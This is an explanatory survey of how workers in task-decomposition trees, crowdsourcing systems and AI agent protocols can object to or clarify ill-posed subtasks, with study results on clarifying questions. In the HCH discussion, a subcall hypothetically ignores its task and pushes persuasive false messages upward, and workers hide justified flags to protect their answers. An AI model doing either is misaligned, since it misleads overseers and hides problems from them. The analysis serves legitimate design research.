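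Under the rule for when to ask, a question doesn't help the current task if its answer arrives after the deadline, but it can still help others. Each question received about 30 views, and some workers later cited the decisions when they reported code that didn't follow them. A decomposition tree could keep a similar record, so that every later subcall could use the same answer about the number of buses.

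The page did little about misunderstandings that nobody had noticed. As in the other study, workers who wrote a function and its tests separately often made conflicting decisions without posting a question, then had to redo much of the work.

A controlled experiment suggests that this way of working can be productive despite such problems. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza compared two groups of seven programmers, who did small tasks in a similar system, with 14 programmers who each worked alone. In about three and a half hours, a group completed an average of 29.5 of the 39 required behaviors, and a programmer working alone completed 5.3. Output per person was about 25% lower in the groups, and code quality did not differ significantly.

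People in the groups could skip tasks and ask questions, but Aghayi and LaToza didn't vary this, so we can't tell from the results how much it helped. The task descriptions were also unusually detailed. In a separate industrial project, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing the materials for six workers. Such careful preparation should prevent many ill-posed subtasks, but it takes time that Aghayi and LaToza did not count in their experiment.

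### Who can change the plan?

In CrowdCode, a program decides which kinds of task exist. Turkomatic, a system that Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann described in 2012, let workers on an online marketplace divide up a job themselves. A worker could solve a task or split it into smaller ones for others. When nobody supervised, the subtasks tended to drift from what the requester, the person paying for the job, had wanted. A requester who watched as workers divided the job could rewrite a bad subtask.

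This is a reason to be careful about letting subcalls rewrite their own tasks. A worker who sees only one branch may replace a question with one that seems better within that branch but doesn't serve the root task. The requester could correct this drift because they knew the purpose, but they had to keep watching to notice it.

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) studied 22 online workers in six teams building web software. Each team followed a workflow, a sequence of tasks planned in advance. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows as an Obstacle to Adaptation*, the workflows made it harder for workers to respond to unexpected events or try other solutions. The workers could chat with one another, but being able to discuss a problem evidently didn't give them enough freedom to change the plan.

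The researchers did not recommend abandoning workflows, because the structure still helped people coordinate. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists one of their proposals, a "panic button" for workers who think a task's design needs to change, with a hired project manager to respond. This is similar to Toyota's cord. They also suggested letting workers send a task back to an earlier stage and telling them what the workflow assumes. The study didn't test these proposals.

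| System | What a worker could do about a bad piece | Evidence of use | Who could change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Complain in the answer, return unused time, or use the chat | Participants discussed problems in the chat | People working on the questions above |
| Relay | Rewrite the notes, or mark a task as too vague | Some did, but nobody counted | Whoever had the current turn |
| CrowdCode, 2014 | Report a bad test, but not a wrong input type | Test writers had to use the wrong types | Workers, within fixed kinds of task |
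| CrowdCode with questions | Report a defect or post a question | 26 questions | The same |
| CrowdCode, 2018 | Report a defect in a function or test | 63 reports | The same |
| Turkomatic | Split the task differently | Subtasks drifted | Workers, and the requester if watching |
| Fixed workflows | Discuss it in the chat | Workers still struggled to adapt | Mostly whoever designed the workflow |

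### What would a proper test look like?

The two CrowdCode studies of defect reports come closest to comparing workers with and without a way to object. But the later study also had different programmers, a different program, longer sessions and a new review system, any of which could have affected the quality of the code.

Nobody knows how many subtasks in the existing studies were defective, so the 63 reports could cover most of the defects or a small fraction. A better experiment would give several groups the same tree, with 20 defective subtasks planted in it, and let only half the groups report defects. The researchers could then measure what share of the defects workers noticed, how many sound subtasks they wrongly reported, and whether being able to report defects improved the final answers.

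The participants also had an advantage over a stateless subcall, because they could learn from one task to the next. In the 2018 study, reviewers gave people's first submissions an average of 2.8 out of 5 and sent 78% of them back to be redone. Workers' scores tended to rise with practice, from a median of 3 on a new kind of task to 5 once they were familiar with it.

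## What could a stateless subcall send back instead of an answer?

In the later version of CrowdCode, a worker could submit a description of a defect instead of the finished task. A subcall can do the same if its caller accepts something other than an answer. It can also ask a clarifying question without remembering anything, because the caller can repeat the original question with the missing information added. More complex designs let a caller return to an earlier conversation, let a worker read the questions above its own, or reopen finished work when someone corrects a question. Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods could make up for a badly worded root question.

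### A reply in plain words

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* reviews many of these designs. The simplest is an ordinary decomposition tree in which each worker has 15 minutes. Ought describes the intended behavior as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Suppose a worker following that instruction is asked "Can the depot handle the new buses?" and can't tell what "handle" means. It shouldn't answer "yes", but it can write its objection in the space for the answer.

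The caller then asks again, and a fresh copy gets the new question. Suppose the first worker had read a 15,000-word survey of the depot. If it replies only "Power or parking?", the next worker has to read the survey again. This reply would be much better:

"'Handle' could mean power or parking. The survey shows enough power for 80 buses (page 12) but room for only 50 beside chargers (page 31). It doesn't cover the mechanics. How many buses are coming?"

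The caller may now be able to finish without asking again. The water company's repair crews did something similar when they handed back a job.

The caller can lose its train of thought too. When callers are real people, Ought's preferred way to handle the wait for subanswers is to give the rest of the caller's work to another person, who sees the caller's notes but not the caller's thoughts. A reply like "Power or parking?" may therefore reach someone who didn't write the original question and can answer only if the notes record what that question was for.

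### Labeled replies

A caller who expects an answer can easily miss an objection. If the list-price worker replies "$390,000, but the maker has a two-year waiting list", a program that fills in a budget may copy the number and drop the rest. The caller can prevent this by requiring a label on every reply.

| Label | Example | What the caller does next |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Power for 80 buses, room for 50 beside chargers" | Uses it |
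| Question | "How many buses are coming?" | Adds the number and asks again |
| Flag | "The grant closed to new applicants last spring" | Checks this, then drops or replaces the subtask |
| Proposed rewrite | "What is the lowest list price of an electric bus that can arrive next year?" | Accepts, edits or refuses it |

A subcall can send back a proposed rewrite of its subtask. This is safer than rewriting the subtask silently, because it leaves the decision to the caller, which has more information about the purpose. When Turkomatic's workers divided up jobs without supervision, the subtasks drifted from what the requester wanted.

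A worker should be able to use two labels at once. The list-price worker has a correct price and also a reason to doubt that the price matters. If it could only choose "answer" or "flag", it would have to withhold either the price or the doubt.

Labels make an objection easier to see, but they don't help a worker notice a defect.

### What do current AI protocols allow?

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets AI agents built by different companies give one another tasks. It reached version 1.0 in 2026, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. An agent can answer a request with a single message or open a task and keep track of its progress. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the states that a task can be in, and two of them allow something like pushback:

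- "Input required" means that the agent needs more information. This interrupts the task, which can continue once the information arrives.
- "Rejected" means that the agent has decided not to do the task. *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, classes this as a terminal state, like "completed" and "failed".

The depot worker would use the first and the grant worker the second. To try again after a rejection, a coordinator has to open a new task, and needs to know the reason for the rejection to write a better one. In one of the two interfaces Corti offers for its agents, a rejected task appears as "failed", with a description attached, so a program that reads only the state can't tell an objection from a crash.

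An A2A agent keeps its task while it waits for input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, now lets a worker ask questions without keeping anything. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how, before July 2026, a tool that needed something halfway through a call could send its own request while the original call stayed open. In the July version, any call can go to any copy of the tool's server (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the copy that asks a question may not receive the answer.

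The new procedure gets around this. Suppose that an AI application asks a tool to order a survey of the depot:

1. The tool's server returns a result with the label "input_required" and a list of what it still needs, such as the kind of survey.
2. It can also include a token that stores its progress so far.
3. The application gets the answer, often from its user.
4. The application repeats the original call, with the answer and the unchanged token attached.
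5. A server, possibly a different copy, picks up from there and returns a result with the label "complete".

This is the simple tree from Ought's taxonomy, except that the token carries forward what the first copy learned, so that work isn't lost. The change is useful to Supabase, a database company that ran its tools without state and so couldn't easily have them ask users anything. It now wants the tools to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting.

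Each request to a server also lists the kinds of question the application can handle, and the Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers to send any other kind. A subcall in a decomposition tree could receive a similar list. If nobody can answer questions, the subcall should state an assumption and proceed.

MCP has no label for "this request is a mistake". According to the changelog in Model Context Protocol (2026), the core protocol has only two labels for results, and an application must treat an unlabeled result from an older server as complete. A tool that detects a mistaken request would have to say so inside a "complete" result or return an error.

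Coding tools have moved in the same direction, at least for questions to people. Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects coding agents to editors, borrows MCP's method of asking users for information. The editor must show which agent is asking and let the user decline. Helpers in Claude Code can't ask the user questions. They can still object in their final message, which is free text, but the main model has to recognize the objection.

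### Returning to an earlier conversation

Under MCP, the caller passes the worker's notes to a new copy of the worker. Christiano's "strong HCH" instead lets the caller send a follow-up message to a worker it has already consulted. Ought calls this internal dialog.

It relies on pointers, which are short references to something stored elsewhere. A worker can pass a pointer on without looking at the contents, or expand it to read them. Ought first uses pointers for data, so that a worker with 15 minutes can handle a whole book. A pointer can also refer to a worker in a particular state:

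1. The coordinator creates a depot worker and gets the pointer @1. This worker hasn't read anything yet.
2. The coordinator asks @1 whether the depot can handle the new buses. It gets back "Power or parking?" and the pointer @2, which refers to the worker as it was after reading the survey and asking that question.
3. The coordinator tells @2, "Both, for 80 buses." It gets an answer and the pointer @3.

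Each pointer refers to a fixed version of the worker, so the coordinator can go back to @2 and reply "Both, for 50 buses" instead. That version's context contains no mention of the 80 buses. A manager can't do this with an employee, who would remember the first conversation.

Ought couldn't keep the same worker between messages with people either. It suggested saving a worker's notes and giving them to a different person for each message, so anything the first person didn't write down would be lost. AI models come closer to continuing as the same worker, because software can store everything they have read and written, as Claude Code does for most of its helpers. The drawback is that a follow-up to the depot worker also includes the 15,000-word survey.

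In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers to other workers. The coordinator could give the routes worker a pointer to the depot worker, which would make Galbraith's lateral relations possible inside a tree.

In strong HCH, a caller might stop dividing the work. If one helper is capable and remembers everything, it is easiest for the caller to keep talking to that helper. The tree then becomes one long conversation, without the small, separate pieces that made the reasoning easy to inspect. The designers could limit follow-up messages, but each limit would remove some of what the pointers were meant to allow.

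### Reading the questions above

Sometimes a worker can clear up a question without contacting anyone. Ought's taxonomy includes a "reflect" command, which turns the tree into data that a worker can examine. In Ought's example, a worker who doesn't know which unit of measurement would be most useful starts a subcall to look at the questions above its own.

This way, the list-price worker could find "next year" in the root question, and the depot worker could look through the coordinator's notes for the number of buses. Neither would interrupt anyone or wait for a reply.

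This works only if someone above the worker has the information. If the coordinator never decided what "handle" meant, the notes will contain the same vague word. The worker also won't learn from them that the grant has closed unless somebody higher up knew. And a worker who reads the notes all the way to the top will learn what the mayor promised, which may bias its answer.

A worker can reasonably read all the questions directly above it, since nine questions of 500 words each come to 4,500 words, but not the whole tree. Ought hoped that reflection would also catch failures that nobody could see from one position, where every worker acts sensibly and the overall plan still goes wrong. But workers would have to find these failures while each seeing only a small part of the tree. Ought thought this would be hard, probably for the same reasons that it's hard to solve any complex problem in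 small pieces.

### Correcting a question after work has started

In all these designs, a worker's answer is normally final once the caller has used it. Ought also describes persistent workspaces, which stay open. Each worker sees one workspace and makes a small improvement or passes. If a caller edits a subquestion, the system marks the workspace below it as stale, meaning somebody should look at it again. If someone changes an answer, the workspace above becomes stale.

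Suppose the depot worker has been planning for 80 buses when the coordinator decides to keep 12 diesel buses for the night routes and changes the depot question to 68 buses. The next worker on that question finds the existing notes on power and parking and only has to compare them with the new number. The list-price question doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so it doesn't need to be reopened. If the depot question had 100 workers below it and the new number affected 10 of them, reopening those 10 would take 90 fewer calls than starting over.

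Persistence also helps when an objection comes late. A worker who discovers halfway through the project that the grant has closed can change an answer the coordinator has already used, and the coordinator's workspace then becomes stale.

No worker sees more than one workspace, so an algorithm must choose which one gets attention next. Ought thought this choice could greatly affect efficiency. Edits can also trigger more edits, because a new answer may lead the caller to revise the question, which makes the workspace below stale again. CrowdCode had a mild form of this problem when corrected typos created new tasks.

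### When the worker keeps rejecting the question

A caller who doesn't understand an objection may restate the question without fixing it. For example, a coordinator might change "Can the depot handle the new buses?" to "Can the depot cope with the new buses?" A new copy of the worker then asks, "Cope in what respect?" This copy doesn't know that an earlier one raised the same objection, and the exchange could repeat indefinitely.

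Ought's trees limit repeated rejections and restatements crudely, by giving each caller a budget of calls, much like the time budgets in Mosaic. The exchange ends when the budget runs out, but the coordinator has gained nothing useful by then. It would be better to attach the earlier objections to each restated question. After two rejections, a rule could require the worker to answer under a stated assumption, or the caller to pass the problem up the tree.

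Repeating a question unchanged can be useful, though, because a fresh copy can give a second opinion. Suppose 5% of subtasks are ill-posed, and that workers reject 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. After one rejection, the chance that the subtask really is ill-posed is

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 27%.

If a second copy also rejects it, and the copies make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to 72%. In practice, copies of one model will often make the same mistake, so the second rejection raises the chance by less. If the system saves replies to avoid repeating work, as Ought suggests, the second rejection adds no information because the caller will get the first reply again.

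### Training a model to object

In amplification, a model learns to predict the answers that the whole tree would give. If the tree replies to the grant question with "The grant has closed", the model should learn to give that reply. But the training data may contain very few such replies. If one subtask in a hundred is ill-posed and workers object to half of those, only one training example in 200 contains an objection, and a model that never objects would still match the other 199.

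The designers could add ill-posed subtasks to the training data. They would also need sound subtasks with similar wording, or the model might learn to object whenever it sees the word "grant". A model that acts as a caller also needs examples of how to handle an objection. Christiano's plans for training assistants partly address this, because the assistants are supposed to learn to check with their overseer whenever they are unsure what the overseer would approve of.

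Unlike an airline or a hospital, the designers can fill every position in the tree with the same model, so they have to develop and teach a procedure for objections only once. Even John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks HCH is a bad way to organize copies of people, accepts that this is a real difference from human organizations.

### Can workers correct the root question?

Wentworth's main complaint about HCH is that people find it hard to split up a problem well unless somebody has already worked out how. He also sees a problem with the root question, which comes from a person. A worker who misunderstands its question can consult the caller or the questions above, but if the root question doesn't convey what the person wants, he thinks the workers have no way to correct it, because the only standard for judging it is in that person's head.

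Suppose the council asks whether to electrify the bus fleet next year, but its members really want less exhaust outside two schools. The tree might correctly report that the city can't get enough buses in time. Moving two routes to other streets would solve the problem, but no worker thinks of it because nobody mentioned the schools.

Joe Collman, who also works on AI alignment, replied that a careful person would start by passing the question unaltered to many teams, not by splitting it up. The teams would take different approaches, and others would compare and criticize the results. At every step, workers would ask explicitly whether they might have misunderstood, and would use pointers to the questions above theirs in the tree for context. If such a tree couldn't answer, Collman saw no strong reason to expect a wrong answer rather than an admission of its limits and suggestions for how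 to proceed.

His proposals deal with different parts of the problem. Parent pointers help with context that gets lost between levels, such as the council's deadline, but they can't recover information the root question never contained.

Checks for ambiguity can reveal more if the questions reach the person at the top. A worker could ask, "Is the aim to save money, to clean the air or something else?" A council member would then probably mention the schools. The workers can't know the council's purpose, but they can get the council to state it. Wentworth's claim is therefore too strong for a tree whose workers can question the person at the top. It holds when they can't, or when the root question seems clear and nobody thinks to ask.

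Redundancy helps against misreadings that vary from team to team. If each team has a 20% chance of misreading the question and the tree follows the majority, three teams reduce the chance of error to about 10% and five to about 6%. These figures assume the teams err independently. If they are copies of one model that all read the same sentence the same way, the chance stays at 20% however many there are.

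Wentworth also replied that an English sentence is already only a stand-in for what a person means, so passing it on unaltered preserves any mistake in it, though he considered this point less central to the dispute. His other reply was that the people in the tree will make all these checks only if they think of them, and nobody can tell from the output that a check is missing, since a report that leaves out the question about the schools still looks finished. He objected that whenever someone finds a problem with HCH, its defenders answer that the humans would deal with it, and he wanted to see the full list of things the humans would have to do.

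Collman thought the reason to have people in the system was that no one could write the full list. He expected a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and its own tree to find most of what was needed. He was less sure about a trained system, which in practice couldn't run such elaborate checks. They still disagree about how reliably careful people notice what they have failed to ask, and Ought's small experiments are too limited to settle that.

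### Do persuasive messages crowd out true ones?

Free-text replies are also dangerous because messages that workers want to repeat will get further up the tree than messages that are merely true, even if every worker means well. Wentworth imagines a worker deep in the tree that ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the caller finds the argument compelling, it passes the message up, and the next caller may do the same.

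The effect can be large in a tall tree. In the HCH tree of ten levels, a message from the bottom has to pass through eight callers to reach the person. Suppose each caller passes on an accurate but dull warning half the time and a gripping false one 90% of the time. Then about four out of 1,000 dull warnings would reach the person, compared with about four out of ten gripping false ones.

The less a subcall can send back, the less room it has to persuade its caller. A worker who pulls Toyota's cord makes no argument and only asks someone to come and look. But a bare "false premise" label would leave the coordinator unsure what to check. A reasonable compromise is to have the subcall return a short statement of fact, such as "The grant closed last spring", and to require callers to check a claim before they pass it on. If each caller stopped just a third of the false messages it would otherwise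 have passed on, only about 0.2 of the ten would reach the top.

That works for claims somebody can check. The coordinator can phone the grant office, but can't as easily check a claim that the council has misunderstood its own interests. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a version of HCH in which workers could run experiments.

He also expected workers modeled on people to protect their own answers by reflex. A worker who has failed might blame the question. A caller given a justified flag might not mention it, because it reveals that the caller divided the task badly. Both are reasons to let someone other than the caller see some of the flags, as CrowdCode did when it sent defect reports to a different worker.

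### Do the failures of human organizations carry over?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who is himself skeptical of HCH, questioned whether Wentworth could draw such conclusions from human organizations. Economists usually explain the inefficiencies of organizations by their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person would have much less to fight over. Human labor is also expensive, while an HCH tree could include as many coordinators as needed.

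Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where almost everyone shared the same goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also doubted that more coordinators would help much, because most organizations could hire more of them and don't, though he acknowledged that managers might avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. Another participant described housemates who trusted one another but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about infection risk. They did better once each person paid the house for the risk they took. Their problem was finding out how much a choice would burden someone else, which shared values don't solve.

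Wei Dai still wanted a theory of why shared values and unlimited labor wouldn't be enough, which is a fair thing to ask of anyone who predicts that HCH will fail because bureaucracies do. His request applies less to the argument about the root question, because that argument would hold even for one person with a single perfectly loyal helper. Persuasive messages can also arise without conflicting interests, since they require only that workers find the same things persuasive as people do.

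Wei Dai's doubt applies to much of the research on employee silence, because a subcall has no career to protect. It applies less to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, whose navigators and builders all wanted it to reach Mars safely.

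## Do AI agents ask when a task is unclear, and does asking help?

AI coding agents do stop to ask people questions, more often on harder tasks. In experiments where researchers removed part of the instructions, agents succeeded less often, but getting answers to their questions usually made up some of the loss. The agents that asked most had been told that something might be missing, and most agents without that warning carried on as if the instructions were complete.

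### When does Claude Code stop to ask?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest dataset on everyday use, with 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On harder tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the tool), and experienced users about 9%.

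Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of stops and a sample of interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
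| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was mainly about a vague or incomplete request. Pushback, such as telling a user that the request rested on a mistake, was not among the common reasons, though the other categories may include some. The largest group of interruptions probably includes many cases where Claude Code should have asked and didn't, since users interrupted to supply information it lacked.

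Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Some stops may come from features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before starting. The data don't show whether the work turned out better after a question. To find that out, researchers need tasks where they know what is missing.

### What happens when part of the instructions is missing?

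In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents could already do, at least in part, and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. A language model chose the pieces and estimated how much each mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. In one task, for example, the agent had to calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance data and salary rates, and then create a payroll file. The altered version named the same files but left out the calculation.

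The researchers then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the deletion mattered. They discarded tasks that had become different tasks but still made sense. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns every user has done the task correctly.

This left 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks. Agents tried each task three times without being able to ask questions and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model that had the original instructions and answered only questions about what was missing. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

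| Benchmark | Attempts in which agents asked | Solved with full instructions | Solved with information missing | Solved when agents could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 50–97% | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18–87% | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 0–81% | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The ranges span the different models, and the other columns are averages across them. On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered 29 of the 52 percentage points lost. The other two rows are harder to compare with the full-instruction results because some original tasks have several altered versions.

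The losses are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose most of the tasks because certain models had solved them at least once in three attempts, and some of those models would have failed a few of them on another try even with full instructions.

Asking questions helped most when the missing information was essential. On the 50 MCP-Atlas tasks that agents had consistently failed without that information, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%. On the 20 tasks where agents could reliably work out what was missing, the model already solved 90% without asking.

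The same model could behave very differently from one benchmark to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, where asking brought it no gain. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and went from 69% to 91%. One possible reason is that a software project gives an agent plenty of files to search, so it looks for the missing detail there even when only the user has it. (All of these models are now about a year old, and newer ones may have different habits.)

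Agents sometimes asked about the wrong thing. A language model reviewed the attempts in which agents asked questions, and found poorly aimed questions in 41% of these attempts and in 58% of the ones that failed. It also often flagged agents for packing several questions into one.

Vague wording hurt performance more than missing details did in a separate test of Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks. The model solved 30% of tasks when the researchers deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing but be too confident that it understands a vague phrase. The question "Can the depot handle the new buses?" is vague in this way, because "handle" seems to specify what to check but doesn't.

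### How many questions are worth asking?

The researchers also changed what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. In one version the user was sitting in a live session, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. These are the results for 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, where the score measures partial progress on each task:

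| What the agent heard about the user | Questions asked | Gain in score from asking, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions each added about 0.13 points of progress, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 only 0.03. By the rule for when to ask, a user willing to answer up to 20 questions for one point of progress would want the agent to ask roughly 186 questions.

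The agent was also fairly good at judging when to ask. It asked about once per attempt when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but only about once in five attempts when the information was easy to infer and the user was busy.

### Why does a warning in the prompt weaken the test?

In the *LHAW* experiments, the instructions for agents that could ask included the sentence "This task may be missing critical information." They also told agents that they should ask the user for missing details and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers.

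The warning makes gaps much easier for the agent to notice. Hofling's nurses would surely have checked the label more carefully if someone had told them that the next telephone order might be an overdose. Every task in the test was also missing something, so an agent that always asked would rarely have been wrong to do so. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, but it may have been good at spotting gaps or may just have followed the instruction.

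The results are therefore better evidence of how much answers to clarifying questions help than of whether agents would ask those questions in ordinary use. A fairer test would mix tasks with complete and incomplete instructions, and mention the tool for asking questions without suggesting that the agent will need it.

### Do agents notice without a warning?

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave no such warning. They tested deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, they collected 176 questions from three junior researchers, each paired with a more detailed version the researcher wrote after disliking an agent's answer. The original questions usually lacked limits on scope, such as a place or period, used everyday words where technical terms were needed,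 or didn't say what kind of answer the researcher wanted.

A language model then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They sorted the agents' responses into three groups: those that asked the user for clarification, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no sign of noticing. These are the ranges across the three benchmarks when all the removable information was gone:

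| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only one kind of information was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 9.5% of cases, and usually in fewer than 3%. GPT-5.2 asked far more often in the earlier experiments. The lack of a warning is an obvious explanation, but the tasks were also different, and these agents had no special tool for asking.

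The agents' reports covered much less of what the original question called for, and their scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a caller who checked them would find little wrong.

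The table probably understates the agents' ability to notice unclear questions. Wen and colleagues checked that the shortened questions were natural and coherent, but some were complete questions on a broader topic. For example, an agent asked which countries adopted home delivery of HIV drugs has no reason to suspect that the user meant during the pandemic. *LHAW* tried to remove such cases.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more points than reports that showed no sign the agent had noticed the gap. This may be because agents noticed mainly the worst gaps. The result also doesn't count against stating assumptions, since nobody in the experiment had a chance to correct them. Nobody answered the agents' questions either, so we can't tell how much of the loss a reply would have recovered.

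These studies all made tasks unclear by removing information, which is only one of the four defects in the bus example. None of them tested contradictory requirements or irrelevant subtasks, and separate benchmarks cover false premises.

### Which missing details matter most?

An agent that asks about everything will waste people's time, so it helps to know which missing information does the most damage. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by having GPT-5 remove certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the software version, from real bug reports for open-source software. On 700 rewritten reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

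They used Shapley values to measure how much each kind of information contributed. A Shapley value averages what an item adds over all the orders in which the items could be provided. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor a description of the correct behavior, 35% with only the message, 25% with only the description and 44% with both. The message adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, for an average of 17. The description adds 5 or 9, for an average of 7. The two averages sum to 24 points, the full gain from having both.

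In the real data, error information had the largest value (0.18), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.10) and a description of the expected behavior (0.06). The confidence intervals overlapped, so the order is uncertain, but error messages are plausibly valuable because they often include the name of the file where the program failed.

How often people omit a detail is a poor guide to how much it matters. Only 3% of the vaguest original reports lacked the software version, but the version ranked third in importance. An agent that learned to ask for the details people most often omit would therefore ask many of the wrong questions.

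### Can a subagent ask for a different task?

So far the agents have been asking users. In a decomposition tree, the worker has to ask another model. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, built a system called PORCHESTRA in which subagents can do this. It resembles AORCHESTRA, but there the main model hears from a subagent only when it finishes. A PORCHESTRA subagent can pause at any point and choose one of three actions:

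- *Submit* returns a result.
- *Revise* requests a change to the subtask, the background information, the tools or the number of steps allowed.
- *Stop* abandons the current approach.

Each message has three parts: a status (what the subagent has done and where it is stuck), a request (what should change), and evidence (quoted tool output). The main model can then change the assignment, and the same subagent continues where it left off.

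In one example, the user wanted to save all the loft apartments in the postal code with the least property crime. The main model already had crime rates for 18 postal codes. It told a subagent to look up the other 12 and find the lowest of all 30, but didn't pass on the 18 rates it had. The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 was 12.17 and asked for the missing rates. The lowest of all 30 was 3.44, which was among those missing rates. A subagent that could only return an answer might well have chosen the wrong postal code.

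GAIA2 is a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, calendar and shopping apps, where new messages can arrive while the agent works. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagent, PORCHESTRA completed 55.5% of 128 tasks. The best alternative, a single agent called ReAct that does the whole job, completed 44.5%, and AORCHESTRA completed 43.0%. The 14-task lead over ReAct could be partly luck, but PORCHESTRA also led by 7 to 8 points with two other models.

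Removing one option at a time tests the effect of the requests better than the comparison with other systems, which doesn't isolate it. When the main model could no longer change a subagent's task, success fell by 10.2 points. Blocking changes to background information, tools or the number of steps lowered success by between 6 and 8 points each. Removing the evidence from the message lowered success more than removing either of its other two parts, probably because the main model then couldn't judge whether a request was justified.

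### Should the caller check in regularly instead?

A main model can also check on its subagents at fixed intervals. Feng and colleagues tried intervals of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Frequent checks helped on tasks where the requirements changed, but they also interrupted subagents that were doing fine and could lower the overall success rate. When the main model stepped in only after a subagent finished or hit an error, it missed problems that produced no error message. Letting subagents decide when to involve the main model worked better overall than either approach.

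Waiting for the subagent to finish is especially bad on long jobs. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in a job of *H* steps, and help is useful only within *d* steps, the chance that the job ends in time is

*d* / *H*.

For a job of 30 steps and a problem that needs attention within 3, that is 10%.

In tests on GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V3.2, the requests accounted for about 9% of PORCHESTRA's costs, and its total cost was 40% lower than AORCHESTRA's because its subagents wasted less work. But only one subagent was active at a time, so questions never queued up for the main model.

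### How close is this to a stateless subcall?

PORCHESTRA's subagents have two advantages over a plain subcall. They keep their whole history while they wait, so the one in the crime example didn't have to look up its 12 figures again. They also see the user's original task. The experiments don't show how well the requests would work if a fresh copy had to continue from the message alone.

In another test, the researchers randomly took tools away from subagents mid-task. The subagents recovered 92% of the time, and the main model stepped in after an average of 1.67 steps. This recovery rate can't be applied to senseless subtasks, because a subagent discovers a missing tool when it tries to use it, but gets no such signal when its tools work and its goal is pointless.

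On GAIA2, the instructions also required subagents to report every new message from outside before doing anything else that had effects, so many of their requests were probably routine news. In one case, a subagent paused three times to ask about incoming emails, and the third contained the confirmation that the task depended on. Such reports are useful, but they are closer to passing on new information than to objecting to the task.

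### How can training discourage questions?

Suppose developers train a model by scoring its replies one at a time. A user asks whether the depot can handle the new buses, and the model's best guess at the meaning is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including a clarifying question, scores 0, then guessing averages 0.6 and asking always scores 0, so the model learns to guess.

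Now suppose the developers change only when they give the score, waiting until the user has replied and the model has given its final answer. If the reply raises the chance of a correct answer to 95% and each question subtracts 0.05 from the score, asking gets an average score of 0.90, and the model learns to ask.

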